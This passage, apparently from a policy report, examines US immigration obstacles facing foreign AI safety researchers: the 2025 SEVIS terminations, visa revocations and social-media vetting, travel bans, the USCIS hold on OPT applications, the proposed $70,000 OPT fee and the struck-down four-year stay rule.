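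About 60% of the AI PhD graduates in CSET's older study went to companies. Of these, more than 40% of the Americans but fewer than 20% of the foreigners worked at small companies. CSET attributed the gap to immigration obstacles, since sponsoring a worker takes a lot of a start-up's money and time. If the same holds in AI safety, foreign researchers will be more concentrated than Americans in large AI companies, and small organisations will miss some good candidates. Non-profits exempt from the H-1B cap may be an exception.

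People who made it into safety research can describe the order of events well in interviews. Their accounts can't establish how often the route works, because someone who ran out of OPT and now writes software in Bangalore is much less likely to be interviewed.

Shvadron and colleagues already have most of the data needed for a proper count. Their dissertation records often name the supervisor, and the matched papers show whom a graduate later worked with and in which country. They also used a language model to sort AI theses into subfields, one of which covers technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security and responsible use, but they have not published a departure rate for that subfield. A five-year rate for people who graduated between 2015 and 2019 should be possible. A 15-year rate would be of little use because it would rest on theses from 2009 or earlier.

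Even that figure would match AI safety jobs only roughly. It might include someone who wrote a thesis on protecting face recognition from tampering and then went to work in banking, and it would leave out a researcher who wrote about ordinary machine learning and later joined a safety team. A better study would start from the staff lists of safety teams and non-profits, trace each person back to their PhD, and also follow the classmates who wanted the same jobs but did not get them.

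## Records of visa pauses, revocations and social-media vetting since 2025

Most of these stay rates predate 2025, when the government began ending students' SEVIS records and revoking their visas in large numbers. Court filings, State Department announcements and news reports cover the period since then.

News reports often say that a student "lost her visa" when the government took a different action, and the difference matters most to someone already working on OPT.

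| Action | Who takes it | Must someone working on OPT stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or delaying a new visa | State Department | No, but if she is abroad she cannot come back |
| Revoking a visa | State Department | Not for that reason alone, but she needs a new visa to return from any trip |
| Ending a SEVIS record | ICE | Yes, according to DHS's published guidance |
| Holding an OPT application | USCIS | A first-time applicant cannot start; a STEM applicant can continue for up to 180 days |

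In late April 2025, ICE told its staff that they could terminate a student's SEVIS record if the State Department revoked her visa with immediate effect. A graduate who learns that her visa has been revoked should therefore ask her school official whether her record is still active before she next goes to work.

### The SEVIS terminations of spring 2025

In mid-March 2025, DHS compared about 1.3 million student records with the National Crime Information Center database, which police forces use to share information. The search produced about 16,000 matches, and 6,400 remained after staff discarded the false ones, according to AIP's account of testimony by Andre Watson, a senior DHS official. Bloomberg Tax reported that a team of 10 to 20 people ran the search.

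The database includes missing persons and people whom police arrested but prosecutors never charged, so a match did not mean that a student had committed a crime. Four students at Michigan universities who lost their records had never faced a criminal charge in the United States, according to their complaint, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises.

DHS sent its lists to the State Department, which revoked about 3,000 visas. The State Department then told DHS to end the SEVIS records of those students and of others on the lists whose visas had already expired, although a student may lawfully stay on an expired visa.

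At a hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), Watson testified that officials had reviewed the matches case by case. The judge at that hearing summed up the correspondence as one email naming the people and another saying "get rid of them all". In California, Judge Jeffrey White found that the State Department took about fifteen minutes to decide that every record on the lists should be terminated, according to Reason. It is still unclear whether officials spared anyone as a result of the review.

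A government witness estimated that officials ended about 5,500 records between January and early May 2025. They had ended about six on their own initiative in all of 2024.

One of the 5,500 records belonged to Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, an Indian computer scientist working on OPT after a master's at the University of Texas at Arlington. *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out her case. Police arrested her for shoplifting in April 2023, and the charge was dismissed that August after she completed an awareness course and community service. The database entry recorded the dismissal in capital letters. ICE ended her SEVIS record on 4 April 2025 anyway, and her university told her the next day. The State Department revoked her visa soon afterwards.

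Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) reports that Watson told the court on ICE's behalf that ending a record was a "red flag" that prompted universities to check whether a student was following the rules. Judge Ana Reyes replied that ICE could simply have contacted the universities, and said the students had received "zero due process". Government lawyers also argued that ending a SEVIS record did not end a student's legal status.

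DHS contradicted the second explanation on its own website, where it said that students whose records had been ended for a violation lost their permission to work and had to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately. A graduate on OPT who kept working would have been relying on the government's argument in court, which the judge in Bushireddy's case found implausible.

### How ICE restored the records

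Students sued across the country, and within days judges began ordering ICE to restore individual records. Bushireddy filed her case on 11 April and won a temporary order on 21 April. On 25 April, government lawyers told several courts that ICE would reactivate records more widely. ICE eventually restored all the records it had ended under the initiative.

In May, ICE told Bushireddy that her record was active again, backdated to the day it had ended, so on paper she had no gap in her status. But ICE could not delete the history of the termination from SEVIS, and her visa was still revoked. The judge said students in this position had to choose between never going home during their studies and risking being refused when they tried to return.

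A past termination could also cause trouble years later, when USCIS considers an H-1B petition or a green card application. Under the settlement in *Vyas v. Noem*, which covers one student, if USCIS questions a later application because of the termination, the student can send it the settlement, and government lawyers must help make sure that USCIS knows the terms. Students who never sued have no such agreement to send.

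Litigation continued after the records were restored. In May 2025, Bushireddy's judge declined to grant her a longer-lasting order because ICE had promised not to end her record again without new information (Chen, 2025, *Bushireddy v. Lyons*). In March 2026, the same judge ruled for her on the main question, holding that a dismissed misdemeanour was not the kind of crime that ends a student's status. Such a crime must be violent and carry a possible sentence of more than a year. ICE may now end Bushireddy's record only for a reason set out in statute or regulation.

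Other students have won similar rulings, including an Indian postdoctoral fellow in South Dakota, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026), and the plaintiff in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in July. Each decision protects the person who sued. Together they make a repeat of the 2025 terminations harder to defend, but a student whose record was terminated would still have to find a lawyer and stop work until a judge or ICE acted.

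### Visa revocations and the reasons given

The State Department said in August 2025 that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year. It attributed about 4,000 of the revocations to lawbreaking, such as assault, drunk driving and burglary, and 200 to 300 to support for terrorism. By January 2026 it put the total at more than 100,000 revoked visas of all kinds, including about 8,000 student visas.

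These totals probably include most of the 3,000 or so revocations that followed the database search. If so, the "lawbreaking" category covers some people who were never convicted. The announcements did not include the students' fields of study or how many of them were in the country at the time.

A student has little chance of overturning a visa revocation. Judges can review what ICE does to a SEVIS record, but they generally decline to review the State Department's decisions on individual visas. She can apply again, though the new officer will see the earlier revocation.

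On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Chinese Communist Party or studying in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of future applicants from China and Hong Kong. He did not define the critical fields, but almost any definition would include AI.

President Trump soon took a different line, saying in June that Chinese students would be welcome under a trade agreement and speaking in August of admitting 600,000. Rubio's announcement is evidence of a risk to Chinese PhD students in machine learning. The size of that risk can't be estimated from the State Department's published totals, because they do not show how many Chinese students lost visas as a result of the announcement.

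### Revocations over speech

A smaller group of revocations concerned political speech, mostly about Israel and Gaza. The best-known student affected is Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish PhD student in child development at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper. The State Department revoked her visa on 21 March 2025 without telling her. Immigration officers arrested her four days later, and ICE ended her SEVIS record. A judge ordered her release in May. She was still enrolled, but she could not take paid research and teaching work until another order restored the record in December.

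The government argued that visas are a privilege and that it may remove foreigners whose conduct supports terrorism, threatens Jewish students or harms US foreign policy. Civil liberties groups answered that the First Amendment protects everyone in the country and that officials were treating criticism of Israel as support for terrorism.

In September 2025, after a trial in Boston, Judge William Young ruled for two academic associations. He found that officials had deliberately targeted non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech to frighten others into silence. His January 2026 order protected only the associations' members.

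In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio*, decided in August 2026, Stanford University's student newspaper and other plaintiffs challenged the visa revocation power itself under the First and Fifth Amendments. Earlier in the case, the judge had rejected the government's argument that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. People who limit their speech because they fear losing a visa may therefore be able to sue before they lose one.

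The speech cases do not involve technical research. An AI safety researcher is more likely to draw an officer's attention by posting about a war than by publishing a paper on deception in language models. But some safety work is political, and a researcher who campaigns for a law the administration opposes, or criticises its AI policy by name, has reason to read these rulings closely.

### The interview pause

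On 27 May 2025, the State Department told consulates by cable to stop offering new interview appointments for student and exchange visas while it prepared wider social-media checks. Applicants with existing appointments could keep them. The pause lasted until 18 June, when the department told consulates to resume under the new rules.

The three-week pause came at one of the worst times of the year. Many PhD applicants accept their places by mid-April, then wait for an I-20 before they can book a visa interview. A student in Bangalore who received her I-20 at the end of May would have found no new appointments, then competed with everyone else who had been waiting when scheduling resumed.

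The new checks also took up officers' time. The June cable warned consulates that they might have to schedule fewer interviews, and told them to prioritize foreign doctors and students at universities where foreigners made up less than 15% of enrolment. Many leading computer science departments are at universities where the share is well above 15%.

In late July, NAFSA reported few or no visa appointments in India, China, Nigeria and Japan. Arrivals on student visas in August 2025 were about 19% lower than a year earlier. That figure includes students returning from holidays, and it does not separate people who failed to get an interview from those who were barred by a travel ban or decided to study elsewhere. A year later, *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reported that 88% of the institutions in one survey blamed visa problems for falling enrolment.

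Graduates already working on OPT could continue throughout the pause.

### What officers look for online

Visa applicants have had to list their social media accounts since 2019. The June 2025 rules also tell applicants for student and exchange visas to set all their profiles to "public". The cable told officers to review an applicant's whole online presence, including search results as well as social media, and to record anything relevant. Keeping an account private may count against an applicant, because the officer can interpret it as an attempt to hide something.

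The cable told officers to look for hostility towards American citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. They also had to look for support for terrorist groups, antisemitic harassment or antisemitic violence. If an applicant had a history of political activism, officers had to consider whether she was likely to continue it in the United States.

The government defends these checks by arguing that a short interview reveals little about someone's intentions and that public posts are an obvious place to look. Few people would object to an officer refusing someone who had praised a bombing. Critics object mainly to the word "hostility", because two officers could read the same joke or protest photograph differently, and a refused applicant may never learn which post caused the refusal. The rules may also silence people who are never refused, since the safest course is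 to post nothing political.

In December 2025 the State Department extended the same review to H-1B applicants. In a separate cable that month, it told officers to check whether visa applicants, especially those seeking H-1Bs, had worked in areas such as misinformation, content moderation, fact-checking, compliance or online safety. Officers were to pursue a refusal if they found that an applicant had taken part in "censorship" of Americans.

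Of the instructions described here, the December cable is the most relevant to AI safety. Online safety work usually means removing harmful posts, but it overlaps with AI safety research. Some researchers train models to refuse dangerous or hateful requests, and some moved to AI companies from content moderation teams. A consular officer with a few minutes to read a CV may not distinguish the two fields. No public case shows an officer refusing an AI safety researcher on this ground, but applicants whose CVs say "trust and safety" should still prepare a plain description of what they did.

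These rules would affect Nandini at her first interview and at each visa renewal. They also make it harder for her to attend the conference in Vienna. Since September 2025, the State Department has told applicants for temporary visas to apply in the country where they live or hold citizenship, and it has ended most exemptions from interviews. If her visa expired during the PhD, she could no longer plan to renew it in Austria on the way back. She would probably have to go to India, with her social media accounts open to inspection, and she wouldn't know when she could return.

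### The travel bans

The first travel ban took effect in June 2025 and covered 19 countries. An expansion that December raised the total to 39 countries and added people using Palestinian Authority travel documents. The bans were still in force on 1 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*.

About half the countries face only partial restrictions, but these generally cover student visas too. A new student visa applicant from Nigeria is therefore in much the same position as one from Iran, which is under a full ban. India and China are not on the list.

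The bans stop people from getting visas and entering. They do not cancel existing visas or end the status of anyone already in the country, so an Iranian on OPT can continue working. If her visa has expired, though, she cannot visit her family and expect to return. (A separate suspension of immigrant visas for 75 countries, which a judge struck down in August 2026, did not cover student visas.)

The administration says that some of these governments do not screen travellers properly or share information, that some refuse to take back people the United States deports, and that too many of their citizens overstay their visas. A high average overstay rate may justify closer checks on student applicants from Chad, but it is weak evidence about a particular applicant with a funded PhD place.

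### The hold on OPT applications

After an Afghan man shot two National Guard members in Washington in November 2025, the administration also began restricting people from travel-ban countries who were already in the United States. USCIS issued two memos, in December 2025 and on 1 January 2026, that stopped decisions on applications by people from those countries.

The USCIS processing hold covered OPT, the STEM extension, H-1B petitions and changes of status, according to Columbia University's *USCIS Processing Hold for Individuals from Travel Ban Countries* (2026). It applied to citizens of a travel-ban country and to anyone born in one. NPR's *Stuck in limbo* (2026) describes an assistant professor in North Carolina who was born in Iran and has Canadian citizenship. He had five months left on his existing status and expected USCIS to leave his H-1B renewal undecided.

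Students could still apply and pay, but USCIS would not decide their applications. Andres Pulido, a Venezuelan graduate of the University of Florida, applied for OPT in October 2025 for a job on self-driving cars that was due to start in February. He drove to the San Francisco Bay Area for the job, then moved back when no permit came. Inside Higher Ed reported on 27 April 2026 that he was still waiting and had begun applying for jobs in other countries. He had paid an extra $1,800 for a fast decision and could not get the money back.

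First-time applicants like Pulido could not work at all, and the 14-month limit on completing OPT kept running. If a student finished her degree in mid-December 2025 and USCIS approved her on 1 July 2026, she would get about seven and a half months of work instead of 12. Some students gave up on OPT and enrolled in another degree to keep their status.

Graduates who had applied for the STEM extension on time could automatically keep working for another 180 days. But someone whose first year of OPT ended on 1 December 2025 would have had to stop on 30 May 2026, when the hold was still in place.

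The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, estimated that the hold affected about two million applications, including one million for work permits. Most of those work permit applications were unrelated to OPT. There is no separate public count of OPT applicants, or of those in AI. Of the listed countries, Iran probably matters most to AI research, because it sends many students to American PhD programmes and CSET found that more than 90% of Iranian AI graduates stayed in the United States.

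USCIS said it needed time to verify identities and personal histories in high-risk countries. Its January memo also cited high overstay rates and fraud, according to BUILA's *US pauses immigration applications for all travel ban nationals*. But USCIS told some news outlets that OPT harms American workers, a concern unrelated to vetting.

The central legal question was whether the president's power to restrict entry also lets USCIS stop deciding applications from people who have already entered. The government said it did. The plaintiffs accepted that USCIS could refuse an application on its merits, but argued that it could not decline to decide. They also said USCIS was discriminating by nationality.

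The first rulings helped only the people who sued. In April 2026, Judge Susan van Keulen in California ordered USCIS to decide the work permit applications of about 30 students and scholars, nearly all Iranian. Eleven were seeking OPT, according to The PIE News' *Relief for some OPT applicants in "immigration limbo"* (2026). The judge found that the government could offer no evidence that the hold would ever end, and that USCIS had missed its own 90-day deadline for issuing guidance. Other applicants would have had to bring their own cases, and some law firms were asking several thousand dollars from people who were not allowed to earn money.

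On 5 June, Judge John McConnell in Rhode Island issued a broader ruling that struck down the policy. Non-profits and labour unions had brought the case, *Dorcas v. USCIS* (2026). According to The PIE News (2026), he wrote that the applicants had done nothing wrong and that the hold arose "solely by the happenstance of their birth". A week later, USCIS said in *Court Order on Hold Policies* (2026) that it strongly disagreed but would follow the order.

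The government appealed and asked to reinstate the policies during the appeal. On 14 August, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit refused to revive the hold in *Dorcas International Institute of Rhode Island v. USCIS* (2026), though the appeal continued. The hold had lasted about six months for people from the first 19 countries and about five for the rest, and it could return if the government wins.

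The appeals court let one related policy resume, under which USCIS may re-examine applications it has already approved for people from the listed countries who entered on or after 20 January 2021. Most current students from those countries arrived after that date. A graduate whose OPT is approved can work, but she can be less sure than her classmates that the approval will stand.

The security argument for holding work permits would be stronger if the government had used the months of the hold to screen applicants. A hold stops law-abiding engineers from starting work but does not remove dangerous people from the country, since applicants can often stay while they wait. A short pause with a published end date and a new screening procedure would have been easier to defend.

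### Cases among AI students

A few of the documented cases involve people in fields close to AI. Bushireddy studied computer science, and Pulido's job was on self-driving cars. Xiaotian Liu, a Chinese doctoral student in computer science at Dartmouth College, sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire on 7 April 2025 after DHS ended his SEVIS record. His case, *Liu v. Noem* (2025), was among the earliest.

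None of the known cases concerns AI safety research, but this is weak evidence that safety researchers were unaffected. The field is small, and court papers often contain little detail about a student's work. A safety researcher could appear in them only as a "doctoral student in computer science" or under a pseudonym.

The SEVIS terminations affected about 5,500 of 1.3 million records, which is 0.4%, or one student in 240. The search selected people by their contact with police, not by their field, so the rate for safety researchers was probably similar if they had similar police records. At that rate, roughly two in a group of 500 foreign students interested in AI safety would have lost their records.

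Rates for the other actions are harder to estimate. The rate of visa revocations over speech depends on who speaks and about what. Estimating the rate of refusals after social media checks would require a count of refusals by reason and field of study, which the State Department does not publish. Delays are even harder to count, because a student who gives up waiting and enrolls in another country never receives a refusal.

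Lawsuits also give a skewed picture of who was affected. The judge in Bushireddy's case pointed out that only students with the means to sue appear in the court records. Lawyers and journalists also tend to choose sympathetic cases, so a dismissed shoplifting charge or a speeding ticket is more likely to become known than a conviction for assault. The rulings show that ICE ended records without a lawful reason in the cases before the courts, but not what share of the 5,500 students had done something that would have justified ending theirs.

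## The dispute over limiting OPT and student stays

The terminations and holds affected particular students, but DHS has also tried to change the rules for everyone in F-1 status. In 2026 it proposed a fee on OPT and issued the rule on four-year stays that a judge has since struck down. The proposals, public comments and judgments are good evidence of what each side argues but weaker evidence of the facts, because most commenters want a particular result. They also concern foreign students in general, not AI safety.

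### Why OPT is lawful

Fishman (2025) points out in *The D.C. Court of Appeals Doubled Down on a Decision* that the Immigration and Nationality Act "contains not one word about OPT". DHS relies on two provisions of the Act. One defines an F-1 student as someone who seeks to enter the country temporarily and "solely" to pursue a course of study. Under the other, the government admits temporary visitors "for such time and under such conditions" as it sets by regulation.

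The Washington Alliance of Technology Workers (Washtech) argued in court that DHS has no power to let graduates stay and work because they are no longer pursuing a course of study. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges disagreed in *Washington Alliance of Technology Workers v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2022).

The majority read the definition of a student as a test for entry. Someone already in the country is no longer "seeking to enter" it, so the definition cannot apply throughout a student's stay. Washtech accepted that students may remain for 60 days after graduating, even though they are no longer studying. DHS's power to set the time and conditions of a student's stay governs what happens after entry, but DHS must use it in ways "reasonably related" to the purpose of the student visa.

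OPT passed that test because a school has to recommend it and the job has to relate directly to the degree. The judges gave computer science as an example of a field where graduates may need on-the-job practice before they can use what they learned in class.

They also relied on the history of practical training. A 1947 regulation let foreign students take up to 18 months of it, and a Senate committee described the practice in a 1950 report. In 1952 Congress passed the present Act with much the same wording. Congress has since amended the provisions on students and work several times without ending practical training.

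The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *Washington Alliance of Technology Workers v. United States Department of Homeland Security* in 2023, and Judge Neomi Rao dissented. She argued that because the Immigration and Nationality Act defines "admission" as lawful entry, a power to set the conditions of admission should not cover years of work afterwards. On the majority's reading, she wrote, DHS could let a farm worker give up farm work and study agricultural science instead. She also thought that OPT lets employers bypass the limits Congress set on skilled work visas.

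The definition of admission is probably her best point. But she accepts that DHS may give graduates a short time to leave, which makes it harder to argue that a student's permission to stay must end when the course does.

### What the ruling leaves open

The Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *OPT Needs to End*. The ruling stands, but it does not bind other appeals courts, which could adopt Rao's view.

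According to LexisNexis' *CADC Upholds OPT Rule* (2022), the majority added that any ambiguity favoured the government's interpretation. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way. The majority in the OPT case relied mainly on text and history, so its conclusion could survive without the deference. Fishman hoped that the justices would reject the same reasoning in *Save Jobs USA*, a case about work permits for the spouses of H-1B holders, but they declined to hear that case too.

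The court said that DHS may allow OPT but does not have to, which is the more important limit for Nandini. The Center for Immigration Studies, a research group that favours lower immigration, argues that the administration can therefore end the programme itself. It is right that this would not take an Act of Congress, but DHS would still have to propose a new regulation, respond to comments and justify ending OPT despite the effect on students who had chosen American universities partly because of it.

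### The proposed OPT fee

On 8 October 2026 DHS proposed a fee of $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later period. The fees for a graduate who used the first 12 months and the STEM extension would total $100,000.

The university would have to pay the fee before its official could enter the recommendation in SEVIS. DHS says that universities could pass the cost on to students or employers, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Certified Schools' First OPT Recommendations* (2026). Shen's *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, points out that the fee applies separately at each stage. If Nandini's university refused to authorise CPT and she used some OPT for her summer internship, she would need three recommendations, which would cost $130,000 in total.

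DHS says it wants to combat fraud, strengthen the immigration system and protect American workers. Its spokesperson said OPT was "never meant to be a back door into the American workforce" (*DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*). DHS expects universities to become more selective once they have to pay for each recommendation. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports skilled immigration, DHS set the proposed fee close to the H-1B fees so that employers would not use OPT to avoid them (*DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration*, 2026).

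The main comment period closed on 9 November. *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) counted nearly 9,000 comments. People can still comment on the paperwork involved until 7 December. Nobody owes the fee unless DHS issues a final rule.

DHS took almost 11 months to finalize its fixed-stay proposal. If it took as long with the fee, the final rule would appear in late August 2027. By then, Nandini's university would have recommended her first 12 months of OPT but not her STEM extension, so she might avoid the $70,000 charge but face the $30,000 one. DHS could move faster, though, and a court could block the rule.

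### The fee and a non-profit salary

The table compares the fee with the lowest advertised research salaries at three safety non-profits.

| Non-profit | Lowest research salary | $70,000 as a share of one year's pay | $100,000 as a share of three years' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $140,000 | 50% | 24% |
| METR | $285,548 | 25% | 12% |
| Redwood Research | $350,000 | 20% | 10% |

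If the Center for AI Safety paid the cost, it would have to find half a year's salary before the new researcher started work, and she might leave after three months. Large AI companies could more easily afford that risk.

Universities are unlikely to pay the fee. According to research cited by Shen, they net about $13,700 a year from a foreign master's student, or $27,400 over a two-year course. They probably net even less from a computer science PhD student, who usually receives a stipend and pays no tuition. If neither the university nor the employer paid, the graduate would have to. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, called this a "pay-to-play" system in its comment, according to Alonso.

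A non-profit that is exempt from the H-1B cap, as METR probably is, could avoid the fee by hiring a new PhD graduate directly on an H-1B instead of through OPT. The graduate would then start using up her six years of H-1B time sooner.

The fee would be hardest on organisations that do not qualify for the exemption and on independent researchers. A researcher with a grant for a year's living costs might need nearly as much again to pay for permission to do the work.

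### The evidence of fraud

In May 2026 ICE announced that it had found more than 10,000 OPT participants at "highly suspect employers". Some were recently formed, and some had given a home address as the workplace of hundreds of students. The Student and Exchange Visitor Program has also found "pay-to-stay" schemes involving schools, their officials, employers and students. In some cases students claimed jobs at companies that did not exist.

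It is hard to think of an innocent reason for hundreds of people to work in one house, and Shen accepts that the misconduct DHS has documented is serious. But the figure counts people at employers that ICE suspects, about 3% of OPT participants according to the Institute for Progress, and DHS has not concluded that all of them committed fraud. The real fraud rate could be lower if many of the employers are genuine, or higher if ICE missed others.

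No public evidence connects these cases with AI safety. Some of the warning signs could still fit AI safety organisations, because several are only a few years old and a new one may be registered at its founder's home. A founder who hires foreign graduates should keep payroll records, contracts and examples of their work in case an inspector asks for them.

DHS argues that the fee would make universities vet the students they recommend more carefully, because a university would have $70,000 at stake. That would make sense if the university bore the cost. If the student paid, the university would have little more reason to check than it has now, and a fake employer could add the fee to the price of its paperwork. The fee would also apply to about 32 participants not under suspicion for every one who is.

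The Institute for Progress argues that DHS could instead write a regulation barring suspect employers from OPT. This fits the problem better, provided employers get a chance to answer the accusation. DHS could also extend some conditions of the STEM extension, such as E-Verify and a signed training plan, to the first 12 months. That would make it harder to invent a job, but it would stop independent researchers from using their first year of OPT to work on a grant.

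### Competition with American workers

Some critics would object to OPT even if nobody abused it. The Washington Examiner's *Eliminating fraud will not fix OPT* (2026) argues that removing fraud would leave "far more fundamental problems". The Center for Immigration Studies' *What's the Problem with Optional Practical Training (OPT)?* mainly objects that employers can fill professional jobs with foreign graduates for years without the H-1B's cap, lottery, fees or wage requirement. It says this makes it harder for new American graduates to find suitable work.

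The description of the rules is accurate. OPT has no annual limit, and Judge Karen Henderson observed in 2022 that it had overtaken the H-1B as the largest source of highly skilled guest workers. Supporters can answer that each graduate's time on OPT is short and that most who want to stay will eventually be subject to the H-1B cap. But employers can hire as many graduates on OPT as they like, for up to three years each.

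The usual reply on wages, that the STEM extension requires pay in line with that of similar American workers, is weaker than it sounds. The first 12 months of OPT have no such rule. The Economic Policy Institute (2015), a think tank with close ties to trade unions, warned before the extension's rule took effect that its wage terms were so vague that officials would find them "virtually unenforceable". According to the Center for Immigration Studies' *ICE's Controversial Foreign Student Employment Programs Not Protecting U.S. Workers*, ICE never carried out the wage analysis the regulation requires. If so, the government does not know how well the rule protects wages.

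OPT also carries a tax advantage, which may be what DHS's spokesperson meant by calling it "a subsidy for cheap labor". Most F-1 students are exempt from Social Security and Medicare taxes for their first five calendar years in the country, and their employers save the matching contribution of up to 7.65% of pay. A master's graduate usually still has this exemption while on OPT. Nandini's will have run out during her PhD, so an AI company would save no payroll tax by hiring her instead of an American.

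A required minimum wage, or equal payroll taxes, would address these complaints directly. A fee would make foreign graduates more expensive to hire without raising their pay, and employers might recover some of the cost by offering them less.

### What the labour-market studies show

The Washtech case established that foreign graduates and American technology workers compete for jobs. Washtech's members showed that they had applied for jobs also open to people on OPT, and nobody disputed that OPT increases the supply of foreign labour in technical fields. The judges ruled that facing this competition was enough of an injury to let the members sue, so they did not need to find that anyone had lost a job or that wages had fallen.

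Shen describes two studies with contrary findings. One, from 2026, found that the STEM extension increased the number of American students earning STEM degrees. The other linked the extension to more skilled workers, more new businesses and more demand for highly skilled Americans. Shen also cites research linking OPT to more innovation and higher earnings for American graduates.

These results are plausible. Foreign students' tuition helps universities fund places for Americans, and a company that can find enough engineers may expand and hire more people of every kind. But the Chamber represents employers that benefit from OPT, so it is likely to choose favourable studies.

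The studies also address a different question from the one the Center for Immigration Studies raises. Demand for skilled Americans could rise overall while new American graduates with the same training as many OPT workers get fewer interviews. To settle this, a study would have to compare Americans entering the same occupations in places with more and fewer OPT workers, and account for foreign graduates going where jobs are plentiful.

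No study has measured the effect on AI safety jobs. The high salaries at METR and Redwood suggest that these employers want scarce skills, not cheap labour. An American can still lose a junior research post to a foreign graduate, though she may benefit later if the graduate's work helps the organisation grow.

DHS's forecast makes the fee harder to defend as a protection for American technical workers. According to Shen, the number of STEM graduates on OPT stays the same in every scenario DHS modelled, and only the number of other graduates falls. If the forecast is right, the fee would not reduce competition for engineering jobs. Most of the fee's critics predict that STEM graduates will respond to it, in which case DHS has underestimated the costs.

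### Security

The security argument deserves more weight in AI than in most fields. A researcher on a company's safety team may work with unreleased models, and a foreign government could try to recruit her or pressure her family. The university official who recommends OPT cannot investigate such risks.

The fee would do little to reduce this danger. A foreign intelligence service could easily pay $70,000 for someone it wanted to place in an AI company, but an honest graduate from a poor family could not. Companies can reduce the danger more directly by vetting staff and restricting who can copy a model.

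Restrictions also harm security. In its comment on the fixed-stay proposal, CSET argued that DHS had ignored the damage from losing PhD students and OPT participants, and that America's adversaries are already trying to exploit its immigration restrictions. CSET's evidence concerns technical talent in general, but the argument also applies to safety research if the people who leave would have found weaknesses in American models.

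### Whether DHS can charge the fee

DHS bases the fee partly on its power to set the time and conditions of students' stays, the same power that supports OPT. Shen replies that the 2022 ruling let DHS decide who may train, for how long and on what terms, but that the court did not consider a charge designed to discourage training.

The Chamber's other legal argument is that the fee is a tax. Immigration law lets DHS recover the full cost of deciding applications, but DHS has not calculated what OPT costs to run, though it did calculate costs for earlier fees. The money would go to the Treasury's general fund, not to fraud investigations. The June 2026 ruling against the $100,000 H-1B charge rested on similar grounds.

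That ruling does not settle the matter, because the H-1B charge relied on the president's power over entry instead. Even so, DHS would have to explain how a payment unrelated to its costs is "reasonably related" to a student visa. That will be harder if DHS has strong evidence that the fee would mainly keep honest students out of training.

### The four-year limit on stays

The dispute over fixed stays has gone further. DHS's *Establishing a Fixed Time Period of Admission and an Extension of Stay*, published on 28 August 2025, proposed to end duration of status.

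| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | DHS published the proposal |
| 17 July 2026 | DHS published the final rule, due to take effect on 15 September |
| August 2026 | University groups and labour unions sued |
| 14 September 2026 | Judge Dennis Saylor in Boston postponed the rule |
| 13 November 2026 | An appeals court put the government's appeal of that order on hold |
| 16 November 2026 | Saylor struck down the whole rule |

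A university can now extend a student's I-20 when her research takes longer than planned. Under the rule, only the federal government could have extended her stay past the fixed date. A student who began a six-year PhD in August 2027 would have had to apply to DHS for an extension by August 2031, with two years of research left. If DHS had refused, she might have had to leave the country without a degree, and therefore without OPT.

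A student would also have had to think about her stay again when she applied for OPT. Compete America, an employer coalition, objected in its comment that the fixed periods did not match how long degrees take and would make OPT harder to use.

Other parts of the rule would have affected people who come to AI safety from another subject. Gibson (2026), in *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas*, reports that it limited changes of course and barred students from taking a new degree at or below the level of one they already had. A physicist with a master's could not have taken a second master's in machine learning. A philosophy student might also have been unable to switch to computer science to qualify for the STEM extension. The 2025 proposal would also have cut the time students had to leave the US after a course or OPT from 60 days to 30, according to *Proposed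 Changes to F-1, J-1, (students) and I Nonimmigrant Classifications*.

DHS said the fixed periods would let officers check regularly that students were following the rules. It told the court that the periods were critical for national security, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Seeks Revival Of Blocked Fixed-Term Visa Rule*. The argument has some merit, because a person could spend many years enrolled at a series of poor schools mainly to work, and a federal officer might notice what a complicit school would not report.

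### The judgment of 16 November

Judge Saylor wrote that DHS had not adequately explained how a discretionary decision after four years would help it "root out cases of fraud", or shown that the benefits would outweigh the "immense costs" of giving up the existing system, according to *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap* (Connolly and Rose, 2026). Under the cap, a fraudulent student could operate for four years before the first check, while universities already report on students through SEVIS.

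He struck down the rule on two grounds. The first was that DHS had acted arbitrarily. *Federal Court Rules in Favor of Coalition Challenging Rule* (2026), a statement from the Presidents' Alliance, one of the groups that sued, says he found that DHS had not properly weighed costs and benefits, answered important comments or considered less burdensome options, such as improving SEVIS.

The second ground concerned only the limits on changing courses and taking further degrees. Saylor held that these limits exceeded DHS's powers because they were not "reasonably related" to the student visa programme, the same test that OPT had passed in 2022.

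DHS could try again to impose fixed stays if it gathered better evidence, responded to the comments and explained why improving SEVIS would not be enough. On Saylor's reading, the limits on study would need a new law even if DHS had better evidence.

As of 18 November, The Dispute Index listed no appeal against the judgment itself. The government normally has 60 days to appeal in such a case, which gives it until 15 January 2027. Unless a higher court intervenes, duration of status remains in force and Nandini can finish her PhD without asking DHS for more time.

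### The separate rule on practical training

DHS is preparing another OPT rule, called "Practical Training", which is separate from the fee and has its own number on the government's regulatory agenda. According to Constangy's *DHS to propose overhaul of OPT program for international students*, DHS planned to publish a proposal by the end of 2025 or early in 2026. OPT's terms were still unchanged in October 2026.

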